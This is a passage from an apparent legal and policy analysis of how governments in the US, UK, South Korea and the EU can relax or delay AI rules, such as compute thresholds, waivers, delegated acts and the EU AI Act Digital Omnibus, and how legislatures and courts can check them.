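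Formal repeal came 18 months after the press release. The law did not cause the delay, since the bureau could have issued an immediate rule at any point. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawn draft probably reflected disagreement inside the administration. The existing procedure kept the rule's text in the code during that time, but the safeguard had already stopped working.

### Raising a reporting threshold tenfold

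Commerce's proposed rule on company reports, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, is a more ordinary test. It would have covered anyone in the US planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations within six months, and anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster. They would have had to notify the bureau every quarter and then answer its questions within 30 days. Those questions would have covered much the same subjects as Biden's order. The bureau had already sent companies a one-off mandatory survey in January 2024, and the rule would have made the reporting ongoing.

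Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and there is no sign that Commerce issued a final rule. It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal, but this matters little because a proposal binds nobody and an agency can stop working on it. The Federal Register notice also cites an older 2012 order that delegates the relevant powers to Commerce, so a later administration could revive the idea without starting from scratch. If Commerce had rushed out a final rule that winter, Congress could have cancelled it in 2025, and the bar on similar rules would then have been an obstacle to reviving it.

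Suppose the rule had survived and a later administration wanted to raise the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. A developer could then use up to ten times as much computation without reporting. The threshold was in the text of the proposed regulation, so officials would have to amend the regulation to change it. The steps they would have to take first depend on the statute behind the rule.

| Statute behind the rule | Steps before the number changes | Court review of the reasons |
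|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulatory statute | Proposal, comments, answers, final rule | Yes, under the APA |
| Defense Production Act | At least 30 days of comments, written responses | Probably, since the exemption covers only rulemaking |
| Export Control Reform Act | None before publication | Not under the APA |

The Defense Production Act would apply to the actual proposal, and officials could probably finish within a few months if they were in a hurry. They could also give a respectable reason for raising the thresholds, which is to keep the focus on the largest developers. That would be consistent with the bureau's position in 2024, when it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, expected that number to grow, and planned to update the thresholds as technology advanced.

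Cost would be a poor reason, because the bureau put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all companies, which is trivial compared with the cost of such a training run. If officials claimed instead that models between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ posed no serious risk, they would have to explain under *Fox* what had changed since 2024. Under *State Farm*, they should also consider a smaller increase, or a simpler form for companies near the threshold. Reliance was the difficulty in *Regents*, but it would be a minor issue here because few people outside government would have made plans based on confidential reports. *Loper Bright* wouldn't help a challenger much either, because the statute lets the president require reports that are necessary or appropriate "in his discretion".

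The harder problem would be finding someone who could sue. A plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury. Companies relieved of a duty have none, and neither would members of the public, who would have had no right to see the reports. Officials could probably give weak reasons for the change without ever having to defend them in court.

### How often agencies lose in court

Judges stopped many deregulatory actions in Trump's first term. *Trump-Era Agency Policy in the Courts*, which the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University's law school compiled, counted nearly four in five cases as failures for the agencies. Earlier administrations had won roughly 70 per cent of their cases. Davis Noll's *Tired of Winning* traced the poor record to agencies that exceeded their statutory authority and skipped required procedures, and found that judges' ideology and the effect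 of appeals did not adequately explain it.

The best figures for the second term are less specific. Bayles (2026), in *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals*, reports on a review of more than 400 lawsuits. The administration lost nearly twice as often as it won but did better on appeal. Education Week (2025) found some resolution in 54 of 72 education cases, and challengers had won at least the first round in 36 of them. Democracy Forward, an advocacy group that itself sues the administration, counts more than 620 suits, excluding those over mandatory immigration detention, and says that the administration lost far more orders than it won (*How Pro-Democracy Litigation Against the Lawlessness of the Trump-Vance Administration is Working*, 2026).

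Supporters of the administration can cite a very different number. Chad Mizelle, a former chief of staff at the Justice Department, put the administration's win rate at the Supreme Court at roughly 90 per cent, according to Fox News. Most of those wins were emergency orders, which let a policy continue while the case goes on. These orders can matter as much as final rulings because, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* notes, a deported immigrant or a dismissed federal worker may gain nothing from winning later.

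These figures are hard to compare, and they can't be used to estimate the odds that a court would block the repeal of an AI rule. The first-term count covered agency policy and left out suits over executive orders that took effect without agency action. The broad counts for the second term combine cases about regulations with cases about funding cuts, dismissals and immigration. Trackers also differ in which rulings they include. Inside Climate News' *Trump 2.0 Environmental Case Scorecard* counts rulings on temporary holds but not procedural ones such as extensions of time.

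A tally of lawsuits also omits repeals that nobody challenged, and it rarely shows how long a rule was not in effect before a judge restored it. It would omit what happened to the main federal AI rules of the past two years. Commerce let the reporting proposal lapse and stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, and no court ruled on either decision.

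## When does a statute let ministers or agencies change its own terms?

If Congress had written the 10²⁶ reporting threshold into a statute, Commerce could have raised it by regulation only if the statute allowed that. Legislatures often let ministers or agencies adjust a number, a definition or a list in a statute, and sometimes let them set a duty aside altogether.

In AI law, legislatures let ministers or agencies amend statutes mainly because technical terms go out of date. Parliament wrote Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 around search engines and services where users share content. Some chatbots fell outside it because they don't search the live internet or let users share content. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes this gap, which ministers wanted to close by regulation rather than wait "for another suitable bill".

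Compute thresholds have a similar problem because they only roughly measure what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. A threshold set at the frontier may, a few years later, miss smaller models that are just as capable. A legislature can still keep the power to change the threshold. Under California's SB 53, the state's technology department reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

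### Four powers and how each could loosen a rule

A statute might require outside experts to test, before release, any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a company had trained a model with three times that amount and wanted to skip the test, officials who wanted to help could do so in several ways, depending on the powers in the statute.

Ministers or agencies with the power to update a computing threshold could raise it to 10²⁷ operations for every developer and present the change as a routine update. They could also loosen the rule by leaving the threshold unchanged while models reached the same ability with less computation.

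A power to add or remove covered systems would let ministers or agencies exempt a category, such as models for scientific research, without changing the numerical threshold. Officials can define a category so narrowly that only one company's product fits it.

If a statute lets ministers or agencies waive duties for one firm, they could excuse that firm from testing, perhaps for two years, while its rivals still had to test. The rivals would then have a good argument for the same treatment. Officials can also attach conditions to a waiver, which lets them replace the legislature's rule with their own terms.

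A power to rewrite the statute's text is the broadest. Officials could use it to do any of these things, and also to delete the testing duty or replace it with a duty to publish a short summary.

### Henry VIII powers in the United Kingdom

In Britain, a power to rewrite a statute is called a Henry VIII power. The Hansard Society's *Delegated Legislation* defines it as a power in an act that lets ministers amend, repeal or otherwise alter the effect of acts of Parliament. The name refers to the king's supposed preference for ruling by proclamation, according to UK Parliament's *Henry VIII clauses*. Igor Judge, once the most senior judge in England and Wales, traced it to the Statute of Proclamations of 1539. In *Ceding power to the executive* (2016), he recalled telling an audience in 2010 that Parliament had enacted just over a hundred such clauses in its last session.

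Some of these powers are harmless. Ministers need one even to update an organisation's name in an act. The Hansard Society therefore suggests looking at what a minister could do with a power, whatever it is called.

Ministers normally use these powers by making a statutory instrument, a legal order that they sign. About two-thirds of the instruments laid before Parliament follow the "made negative" procedure, in which the minister signs first and the instrument remains law unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. The House of Commons is not guaranteed a debate or vote in that time. More important instruments usually follow the "draft affirmative" procedure, in which the Commons, and usually the Lords, must approve the text before the minister can sign it. Approval normally takes four to six weeks.

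Under either procedure, members can almost never amend the text, so a member who objects to one part of an order has to accept or reject the whole. The Lords have more power here than over most bills. The Commons can usually override them on a bill under the Parliament Acts, but those acts don't cover delegated legislation, so a Lords rejection is final, as UK Parliament's *Delegated legislation* explains.

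Between 1950 and June 2022, Parliament rejected only 16 instruments, and the Commons rejected none after 1979. The count probably understates Parliament's influence, because ministers can withdraw an instrument that they expect Parliament to reject. Still, the Commons is unlikely to reject an instrument when the government has a majority there. The courts are a greater risk to the government, because they can strike down an instrument that goes beyond the minister's power, although they cannot strike down an act.

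A recent example is the power over chatbots, which the government added to the Crime and Policing Bill in March 2026 after the communications regulator, Ofcom, admitted that it could not deal with sexualised deepfakes made by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that the final act contains a power to make regulations on illegal AI-generated content.

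*UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports objections to these powers. Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises a network of online safety campaigners, said that ministers could use them to add the equivalent of a third of the Online Safety Act. Owen Bennett, formerly of Ofcom, worried that the public would lose trust in the act if "the minister of the day" could amend it. In the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a member of the Lords complained of "Henry VIII powers, to the power of 10". But Elena Martellozzo, who researches online sexual abuse, told Yan that the powers were tied to specific harms and didn't necessarily give ministers unlimited discretion.

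Martellozzo's point matters if a future minister wants to weaken the rules. As the government described the clause in March, ministers can exempt types of AI service or set thresholds below which a service escapes regulation, but only to reduce the risk to UK users from illegal AI-generated content and from AI used to commit certain serious offences. A minister would struggle to show that relieving search engines of their existing duties served that purpose. It would be easier to cut back rules an earlier minister had made for chatbots, since those were never in the original act.

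The same limit makes the power less useful for tightening the rules. Woods noted that people also worry about addiction and chatbots' effects on mental health, which regulations confined to illegal activity would not cover.

### The AI Growth Lab

The chatbot power was meant to extend regulation, but *AI Growth Lab*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in October 2025, proposed a power to relax it. The lab would be a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies sell a product to real customers while exempt from some of the usual rules.

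Under DSIT's proposal, Parliament would first pass an act letting ministers create sandboxes. A minister would then make a statutory instrument that temporarily changed named rules for a particular use, such as AI in planning decisions. Companies would apply for licences, which would set the conditions and monitoring for each trial. If a trial went well, ministers could make the change permanent and extend it from the licensed companies to everyone through another instrument, without a new act.

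DSIT gave medical scans as an example. British radiation rules require an identifiable, registered professional to take responsibility for interpreting each scan, so an AI system can flag a possible tumour or draft a report but cannot work alone. The lab could lift that requirement for a trial. DSIT argued that humans should not have to double-check a properly validated model that matches or beats them.

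It also proposed "red lines" that ministers could never modify, intended to cover consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. But the rule that a qualified person must answer for a scan also looks like a safety provision. How much the red lines protected would depend heavily on how the act defined them, including whether it named particular laws or only broad subjects.

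The government has since included the idea in a wider Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in May 2026. The bill would create powers to modify or suspend existing laws for trials of AI, medicines, autonomous ships and other technologies. *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) say that there will be safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights, and that the bill is not about deregulation. They also say that successful changes can "quickly be embedded permanently into law". In July, the government's guidance for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), named the AI Growth Lab as one use of the powers.

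None of these powers existed by late November 2026. Chancellor John Healey said in September that they would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), but Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still described the bill as "proposed" on 25 November. So far the government has launched only an advisory version of the lab, which opened for legal services in June. Companies in it get help from four regulators, but their legal duties stay the same, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*.

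Chris Carr, who spent three years developing an earlier bill on regulators, praised the plan to make changes permanent as "the mother of all Henry VIII powers". He argued in *The Regulating For Growth Bill* (2026) that Parliament has too little time to keep statutes up to date. For example, riding an e-scooter on a public road is still illegal years after the transport department proposed a bill on it. Carr also pointed to a product safety act of 2025, which gave ministers narrower powers after a Lords committee objected that the proposed ones were too broad. He expects that Parliament will have to legislate again sooner as a result.

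Carr makes a good case for letting ministers change rules quickly, but a shortage of parliamentary time is also a reason for caution, because a Parliament too busy to update an act may also be too busy to restore a protection that ministers have removed. The government describes the sandbox powers as a way to relax rules, so they would do little to help a minister strengthen a weak rule.

Britain has little frontier AI law for ministers to relax. It still had no comprehensive AI statute in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, so the sandbox powers would mostly affect rules on medicine, transport and other sectors. Ministers have recently sought more control over frontier developers. In October they added a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would give them very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world,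 as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

### South Korea's presidential decree

South Korea's general AI statute, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify and reduce risks and be able to respond to safety incidents. The National Assembly left the compute threshold for which systems count to a presidential decree, and the government set it at 10²⁶ operations. The decree adds conditions about how advanced and how risky a system is, so a model above the threshold can still be exempt.

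To change a decree, a ministry drafts the new text and normally takes public comments for about 40 days. The cabinet then considers it and the president signs it. The Assembly doesn't vote on it. One of its committees can examine the decree afterwards and object that it conflicts with the act, but the government can keep the text anyway.

The Korean president can set the act's threshold but cannot change its wording, so this isn't a Henry VIII power. The effect on developers may still be much the same. If the president raised the threshold to 10²⁷, the act would cover fewer models without any change to its text. The Korean constitution requires the legislature to define the scope of what it delegates, but because the act leaves the number blank, a court would have little basis for judging a new one.

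The Assembly kept more control over "high-impact" AI, its term for systems used in sensitive fields such as health care, hiring and lending. The act lists these fields and lets the president add others by decree. A president could later remove those additions, but only the Assembly can remove a field listed in the act.

The act allows fines of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for failures such as not telling users that they are dealing with AI. A developer that neglects the safety duties can be fined only if it also ignores an order to comply. The science ministry decided on its own to hold back fines for at least the first year to give companies time to adjust. The Assembly had already delayed the whole act until a year after its promulgation.

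### Waivers in the United States

American statutes often let agencies excuse people from rules in cases of unusual hardship. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013), by the law professors David Barron and Todd Rakoff, examines a broader power that they call "big waiver". It lets an agency set aside a statute's central requirements when the agency thinks another policy would be better.

The No Child Left Behind Act, for example, required states to bring all pupils up to a set standard in reading and mathematics by 2014. When that became plainly impossible and Congress failed to revise the law, the Obama administration offered waivers, and more than 40 states eventually received one. In return, states had to adopt policies that the act had never required, including new systems for evaluating teachers. The education secretary thus imposed new requirements by using a power to waive existing ones.

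Barron and Rakoff defended big waiver, in which Congress writes detailed rules and lets an agency waive them. In ordinary delegation, Congress states a broad goal and the agency writes the rules. They argued that big waiver respects Congress more, because Congress's choice remains in force until an agency gives reasons for departing from it. It also lets Congress pass detailed laws without fearing that gridlock will preserve them long after they stop working.

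Their argument suits AI in one respect, since a legislature could set strict duties now and let an agency drop those that proved useless. But a default rule offers little protection if the officials in charge oppose it and can waive it on their first day. Gridlock also makes it hard for Congress to take back the waiver power, because a president who wants to keep it can veto the repeal.

The SANDBOX Act, a bill proposed by Republican Senator Ted Cruz in September 2025, would let a company apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver of federal regulations that impede its AI product. The office would pass the application to the agency responsible for the rule, which would weigh the benefits against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic harm and deceptive practices. An agency that missed its deadline, normally 90 days, would count as having no objection.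 If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office's director, who could overrule the agency.

Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years, long enough to cover several generations of AI models and at least two presidential terms. The director could also waive rules made by agencies with more expertise. Unlike the head of an independent commission, the director works directly for the president.

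Congress would receive an annual report on the waivers, with a list of rules that the director thought it should amend or repeal, and could approve those changes through a fast-track vote. To stop a waiver, Congress would normally have to pass a new law and probably overcome a veto, because the fast-track procedure in the Congressional Review Act does not cover rules that apply only to particular companies. A British minister would at least have to lay an instrument before Parliament to create a sandbox.

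### How much does the US Constitution limit these powers?

The Line Item Veto Act of 1996 gave the president something close to a Henry VIII power. He could sign a bill and then, within five days, cancel individual spending items and certain tax benefits in it. The Supreme Court struck the act down by six votes to three in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). The Constitution requires the same procedure for amending or repealing a statute as for passing one, and the Court held that President Bill Clinton had in effect amended two statutes on his own by cancelling items in them.

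The Court had allowed something similar in *Field v. Clark* (1892), when Congress let the president end duty-free imports of sugar and other goods from countries that taxed American products unfairly. The Court said that case differed because the president had acted on conditions that arose after Congress passed the law, had a duty to act once he found them, and was carrying out Congress's policy. Clinton had rejected a policy that Congress had just adopted.

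On that reasoning, an AI statute that let the president delete a testing duty from its text would probably be unconstitutional. But Congress could write that developers must test their models "unless the secretary finds that testing is unnecessary", and the secretary could then release developers from the duty without changing the text. Justice Antonin Scalia objected to much the same distinction in his dissent. He saw no real difference between cancelling a spending item and declining to spend the money, which Congress had long let presidents do.

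Lower courts have read *Clinton* narrowly. In 2005 Congress let the secretary of homeland security waive any legal requirement that he thought would slow the construction of border barriers, and he used this power to set aside dozens of environmental and other laws. A federal judge upheld the power in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Chertoff* (2007) because the waived laws still applied in full everywhere else. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A waiver for one AI company would be even easier to defend. A permanent waiver for every developer would look more like a repeal, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on one.

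The other limit is the nondelegation rule, under which Congress may not give away its power to legislate. In practice, Congress has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the executive. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one in only two cases, both in 1935.

Opponents of broad delegation hoped to revive the rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, and the Federal Communications Commission sets the rate every quarter without a numerical cap from Congress. The Court upheld the scheme six to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. The majority held that it had, because the commission could raise only what was "sufficient" to support certain kinds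 of service.

Most powers that Congress might plausibly give an agency over AI would pass that test. A statute could tell the agency to keep a compute threshold at the level of the most capable models, or to grant waivers only where the benefits outweigh named risks, as Cruz's bill would. The Supreme Court has upheld even a power to act in the "public interest". The three dissenters, led by Justice Neil Gorsuch, would require more from Congress, but they would need two more votes for a majority.

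A stronger nondelegation rule would not necessarily protect safeguards either. If a court struck down a power to waive a testing duty, developers would still have to test. But if it struck down the power to set a threshold that the statute itself doesn't specify, as in South Korea's, there might be no threshold to apply. Developers would have the best reason to bring that second case.

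## How far can the European Commission weaken the EU AI Act?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can shorten the AI Act's list of high-risk uses and raise its compute threshold without a new law, although both powers have conditions. It needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council of member states to lift a ban, delete a duty or postpone a starting date. In November 2025 the Commission asked them for a package of changes, including a delay. Eight months later it had the delay, but Parliament and the Council had refused to let it control the timing.

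The Act became law in 2024. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Others are products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, or safety parts of those products. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for frontier models.

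### The treaty rule on delegation

The EU has an explicit nondelegation rule in its treaties, whereas the US Supreme Court derived its rule from a general clause about legislative power. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to give the Commission power to "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of that law through measures called delegated acts. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power, and only the legislature may decide the essential elements.

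The treaty does not define "essential", so the Court of Justice has had to. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), it annulled rules the Council had adopted without Parliament's consent, which let border guards stop, search and seize ships at sea. The Court held that only the full legislature can adopt rules that involve political choices and serious interference with fundamental rights. By that reasoning, the AI Act's bans are almost certainly essential. A number such as the compute threshold probably isn't, and the legislature delegated the power to change it.

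The Commission also adopts implementing acts under Article 291 of the same treaty. These set uniform conditions for applying a law and cannot change its text. A committee of national officials can block most of them, but Parliament has no veto. Under the AI Act, the Commission uses them for practical matters, such as how companies apply to test products in a regulatory sandbox.

### Shortening the high-risk list

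The Commission could use two delegated powers to reduce the number of systems classed as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording of both. One of them, Article 7(3), allows the Commission to remove a use from Annex III if the use no longer poses significant risks and the removal "does not decrease the overall level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights" under EU law.

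Under Article 6, a system on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. The Commission can add conditions or change the existing ones, but it needs "concrete and reliable evidence" that the list includes systems that pose no significant risk. Article 6(8) again forbids it to decrease the overall level of protection, this time the level "provided for by this Regulation".

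The difference in wording matters somewhat. When the Commission removes a use from the list, it can argue that another EU law, such as data protection law, makes up for the loss. When it widens an exemption, it has to preserve the AI Act's own level of protection. Both tests concern the "overall" level, so the Commission could try to justify a weaker rule in one place with a stronger rule elsewhere. EU courts also usually overturn the Commission's complex technical judgements only when it has made an obvious error.

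If the Commission wanted to take software that ranks job applicants off the Act's high-risk list, it would have to consider whether such software had already caused harm, how much people depended on the result and whether they were in a weak position relative to the company using it. Job applicants plainly are, so removal would be hard to justify. The Commission could instead write an exemption for systems that only prepare a ranking for a human recruiter. But the Act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk regardless of exemptions, and ranking applicants normally involves profiling. The Commission cannot amend the profiling rule, which is outside the part of Article 6 it has the power to change.

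The Commission's power to tighten the Act is also limited. It can add uses to Annex III only if they fall within an existing area and are at least as risky as the uses already listed. Adding a new area requires legislation.

The Commission can also influence the list less formally, through guidelines with examples of what is and isn't high-risk. Neither Parliament nor the Council votes on these guidelines. They do not bind courts, but companies are unlikely to follow costly rules that the Commission has said do not apply to them.

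### Raising the compute threshold

The Commission's most important power over frontier models is in Article 51. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in South Korea's decree.

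The Commission must amend this threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. Article 51 contains no clause against lowering protection. It mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since it would otherwise miss capable smaller models. More efficient hardware makes large training runs more common, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the category is to cover only the leading models.

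If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, a developer that had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train its model would no longer face the presumption. The Commission could still designate the model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. But it would have to choose to reimpose duties it had just lifted.

The Commission could probably defend in court a decision to raise the threshold that determines which frontier models have the strictest duties. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so the threshold arguably has to rise as those models improve, even if the models below it are as dangerous as before. The Act therefore protects the threshold less well than it protects the list of high-risk uses, which includes software for hiring and lending.

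### How Parliament and the Council can stop a delegated act

After adopting a delegated act, the Commission must notify Parliament and the Council. Under Article 97, either can object within three months and can extend that period by another three. They cannot amend the text, and if neither objects, the act enters into force. The British Parliament has similar powers over most statutory instruments.

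Objecting to a delegated act is harder than winning an ordinary vote. The treaty requires a majority of all members of Parliament, including those who are absent, and in the Council it requires at least 20 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. In July 2022, opponents in Parliament tried to stop a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments. They needed 353 votes and got 278. Austria then challenged the act in the EU's General Court and lost in 2025.

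Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid. Most of the powers run for five years from 1 August 2024, then renew automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on its use of the powers before each renewal, which gives both institutions a regular occasion to reconsider them.

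Member states, Parliament and the Council can ask the Court of Justice or the General Court to annul a delegated act without showing that it harmed them. In the US, by contrast, there might be nobody able to sue over the repeal of a reporting rule. But an EU court would usually refuse to hear a campaign group's case, because private parties have to show that an act concerns them directly.

### From proposal to law in eight months

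The Commission needed a new law to delay the high-risk duties, since Article 113 of the Act set the dates and the Commission has no delegated power to change them. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. (An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once.) White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the wider package on digital law to which the proposal belonged. In the proposal, the Commission cited a public consultation, a "reality check" with companies and a panel of small and medium-sized firms.

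The omnibus went through the ordinary procedure, in which Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), negotiators hoped to finish in late April but disagreed about Annex I, the list of product laws that overlap with the Act. They reached a deal on 7 May.

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June. The right-wing group Patriots for Europe submitted a motion to have members vote on individual amendments instead, and the European Conservatives and Reformists had eleven amendments ready. None of the amendments passed, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council approved the deal on 29 June, and the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect three days later and is the first formal set of amendments to the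 Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The timing probably helped the Commission. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, six days after the omnibus took effect, and the technical standards companies needed were not ready. If Parliament had held out into the autumn for a better text, those duties would have started in the meantime. Mondaq's lawyers noted this pressure in the spring.

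### Who decides when the duties start?

The Commission had proposed that its own decision should trigger the high-risk duties. Once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, the duties would have started six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for products. Without that decision, they would have started anyway, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

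The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), drops the trigger and sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Companies therefore know when to be ready, and the Commission cannot change the dates by deciding whether standards are good enough.

But the Commission had proposed these same dates as the latest possible, and its decision could only have brought the duties forward. By refusing the trigger, Parliament and the Council denied the Commission a new discretion but accepted the longest delay it had asked for, which was 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products.

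### A new power over products

The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight for AI in products whose own safety laws already give equivalent or better protection. The Commission has to do this by delegated act, so Parliament and the Council can object. It must adopt the first such acts by 2 August 2027.

Makers of medical devices, for example, already have to manage their devices' risks under the EU's medical device rules. The Commission could decide that those rules are strict enough and excuse them from the AI Act's parallel duty. It would have to name the systems, duties and conditions involved, and the exemption must not "reduce the overall level of protection" that the AI Act provides.

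Much depends on what the Commission accepts as equivalent. A medical device maker's process may be thorough at finding mechanical faults but do little to detect that an algorithm is less accurate for some groups of patients. The omnibus's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its operative text, list bias among the risks specific to AI, along with unpredictable model behaviour. A maker could still argue that its process is equivalent, and would find it easier to persuade the Commission than to get a new law through Parliament.

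For machinery, the legislature went further and removed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties itself. The Commission must replace them with matching requirements in the annex of the EU's Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Protection for people who work near AI-controlled machines used to be set by statute but will now depend on a delegated act that the Commission has yet to write. The legislature has told the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

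The Commission has missed such deadlines before. It was supposed to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the General Court found that the Commission had broken the law by failing to do so, but the Commission did not adopt the criteria for biocides until 2017. A similar delay over machinery would leave a gap in the rules, because the courts could rule the delay unlawful but could not write the missing rules themselves.

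### What the legislature refused

Parliament and the Council changed several of the Commission's other proposals, mostly to keep more of the original Act.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | A Commission decision, with latest dates | Fixed dates |
| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Governments encourage companies to improve it | Companies must take measures, but need not reach a set level |
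| Registering systems that a company considers exempt | No longer required | Still required, with less information |
| Using sensitive personal data to check for bias | Where necessary | Where strictly necessary |
| Machine-readable marks from existing generative systems | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | No new ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

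Companies decide for themselves whether their system qualifies for an exemption, so the registration duty is a useful check on them. Under the Commission's proposal, a company would have kept its reasoning on file and shown it to the authorities on request, and the public would not have known the system existed. The final law keeps the public register but drops two items from the form, including the company's short summary of why the exemption applies. A journalist can therefore find the system and see which exemption the company claims, but can no longer read its reasons.

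The AI literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025, required companies to make their best efforts to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Companies now have to "support the development" of that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. This is weaker than the original duty, though the Commission had wanted no duty on companies.

The Commission can abandon a proposed safeguard without a vote. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. It withdrew the proposal later that year. In most fields only the Commission can propose EU laws, so Parliament could ask for a new liability bill but could not introduce one.

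### A rollback or a repair?

The digital rights network EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) call the omnibus a rollback of rules before they applied. The Commission and its supporters answer that the standards were late and that the duties remain. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the changes as targeted and the Act's risk-based approach as intact.

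The supporters are right that most of the high-risk requirements survive. A company that sells hiring software will still have to manage its risks, document how it works and allow for human oversight. Without standards, the company and the national authorities would have had to guess what compliance required in August 2026, and several of those authorities had not been set up yet. The omnibus also did not only loosen the rules, since it added a ban on AI that produces sexual images without consent or child abuse material.

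But the supporters' argument omits a permanent effect of the delay. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Moving the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 extends this exemption to every stand-alone system launched between those dates. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that a company that has sold a single copy by the deadline can go on selling the same model without new obligations. Companies revise AI software often, so many systems will lose the exemption fairly soon, and those used by public authorities will lose it in August 2030 in any case. But a company that doesn't significantly change a system's design could keep selling it to private customers for years.

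The argument about late standards is also weaker coming from the Commission than from a company. Private European bodies write the standards, and national governments were responsible for their own authorities. But the Commission had to publish guidelines on high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, and the omnibus cites delayed guidance as a reason for postponing the duties. There is no evidence that the Commission was late on purpose, but an executive that controls the preparations for a law can fall behind and then use the delay as a reason to ask for more time.

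The critics' description fits the high-risk duties better than the rules on frontier models. The omnibus did not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the duties to assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect models against theft, which had applied since August 2025. The legislature removed the Commission's power to adopt an implementing act approving a code of practice for these models, but companies can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

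The omnibus also gave the Commission more responsibility for enforcement. Its AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the office's powers, which include inspecting a company's premises and imposing fines. If a national authority asks the office to act against a company, it has four months to say whether it will, and must give reasons if it refuses. This shift could well make enforcement against large developers more effective, since a small country's regulator may struggle to investigate them, but it also means fewer authorities can act if the Commission decides not to.

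If standards are late again in 2027, the Commission could not postpone the duties by delegated act, but it could propose another omnibus. Parliament and the Council would again have to choose between delaying the duties and letting them apply before companies know how to meet them.

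## Can an executive leave a statute in force and still stop it working?

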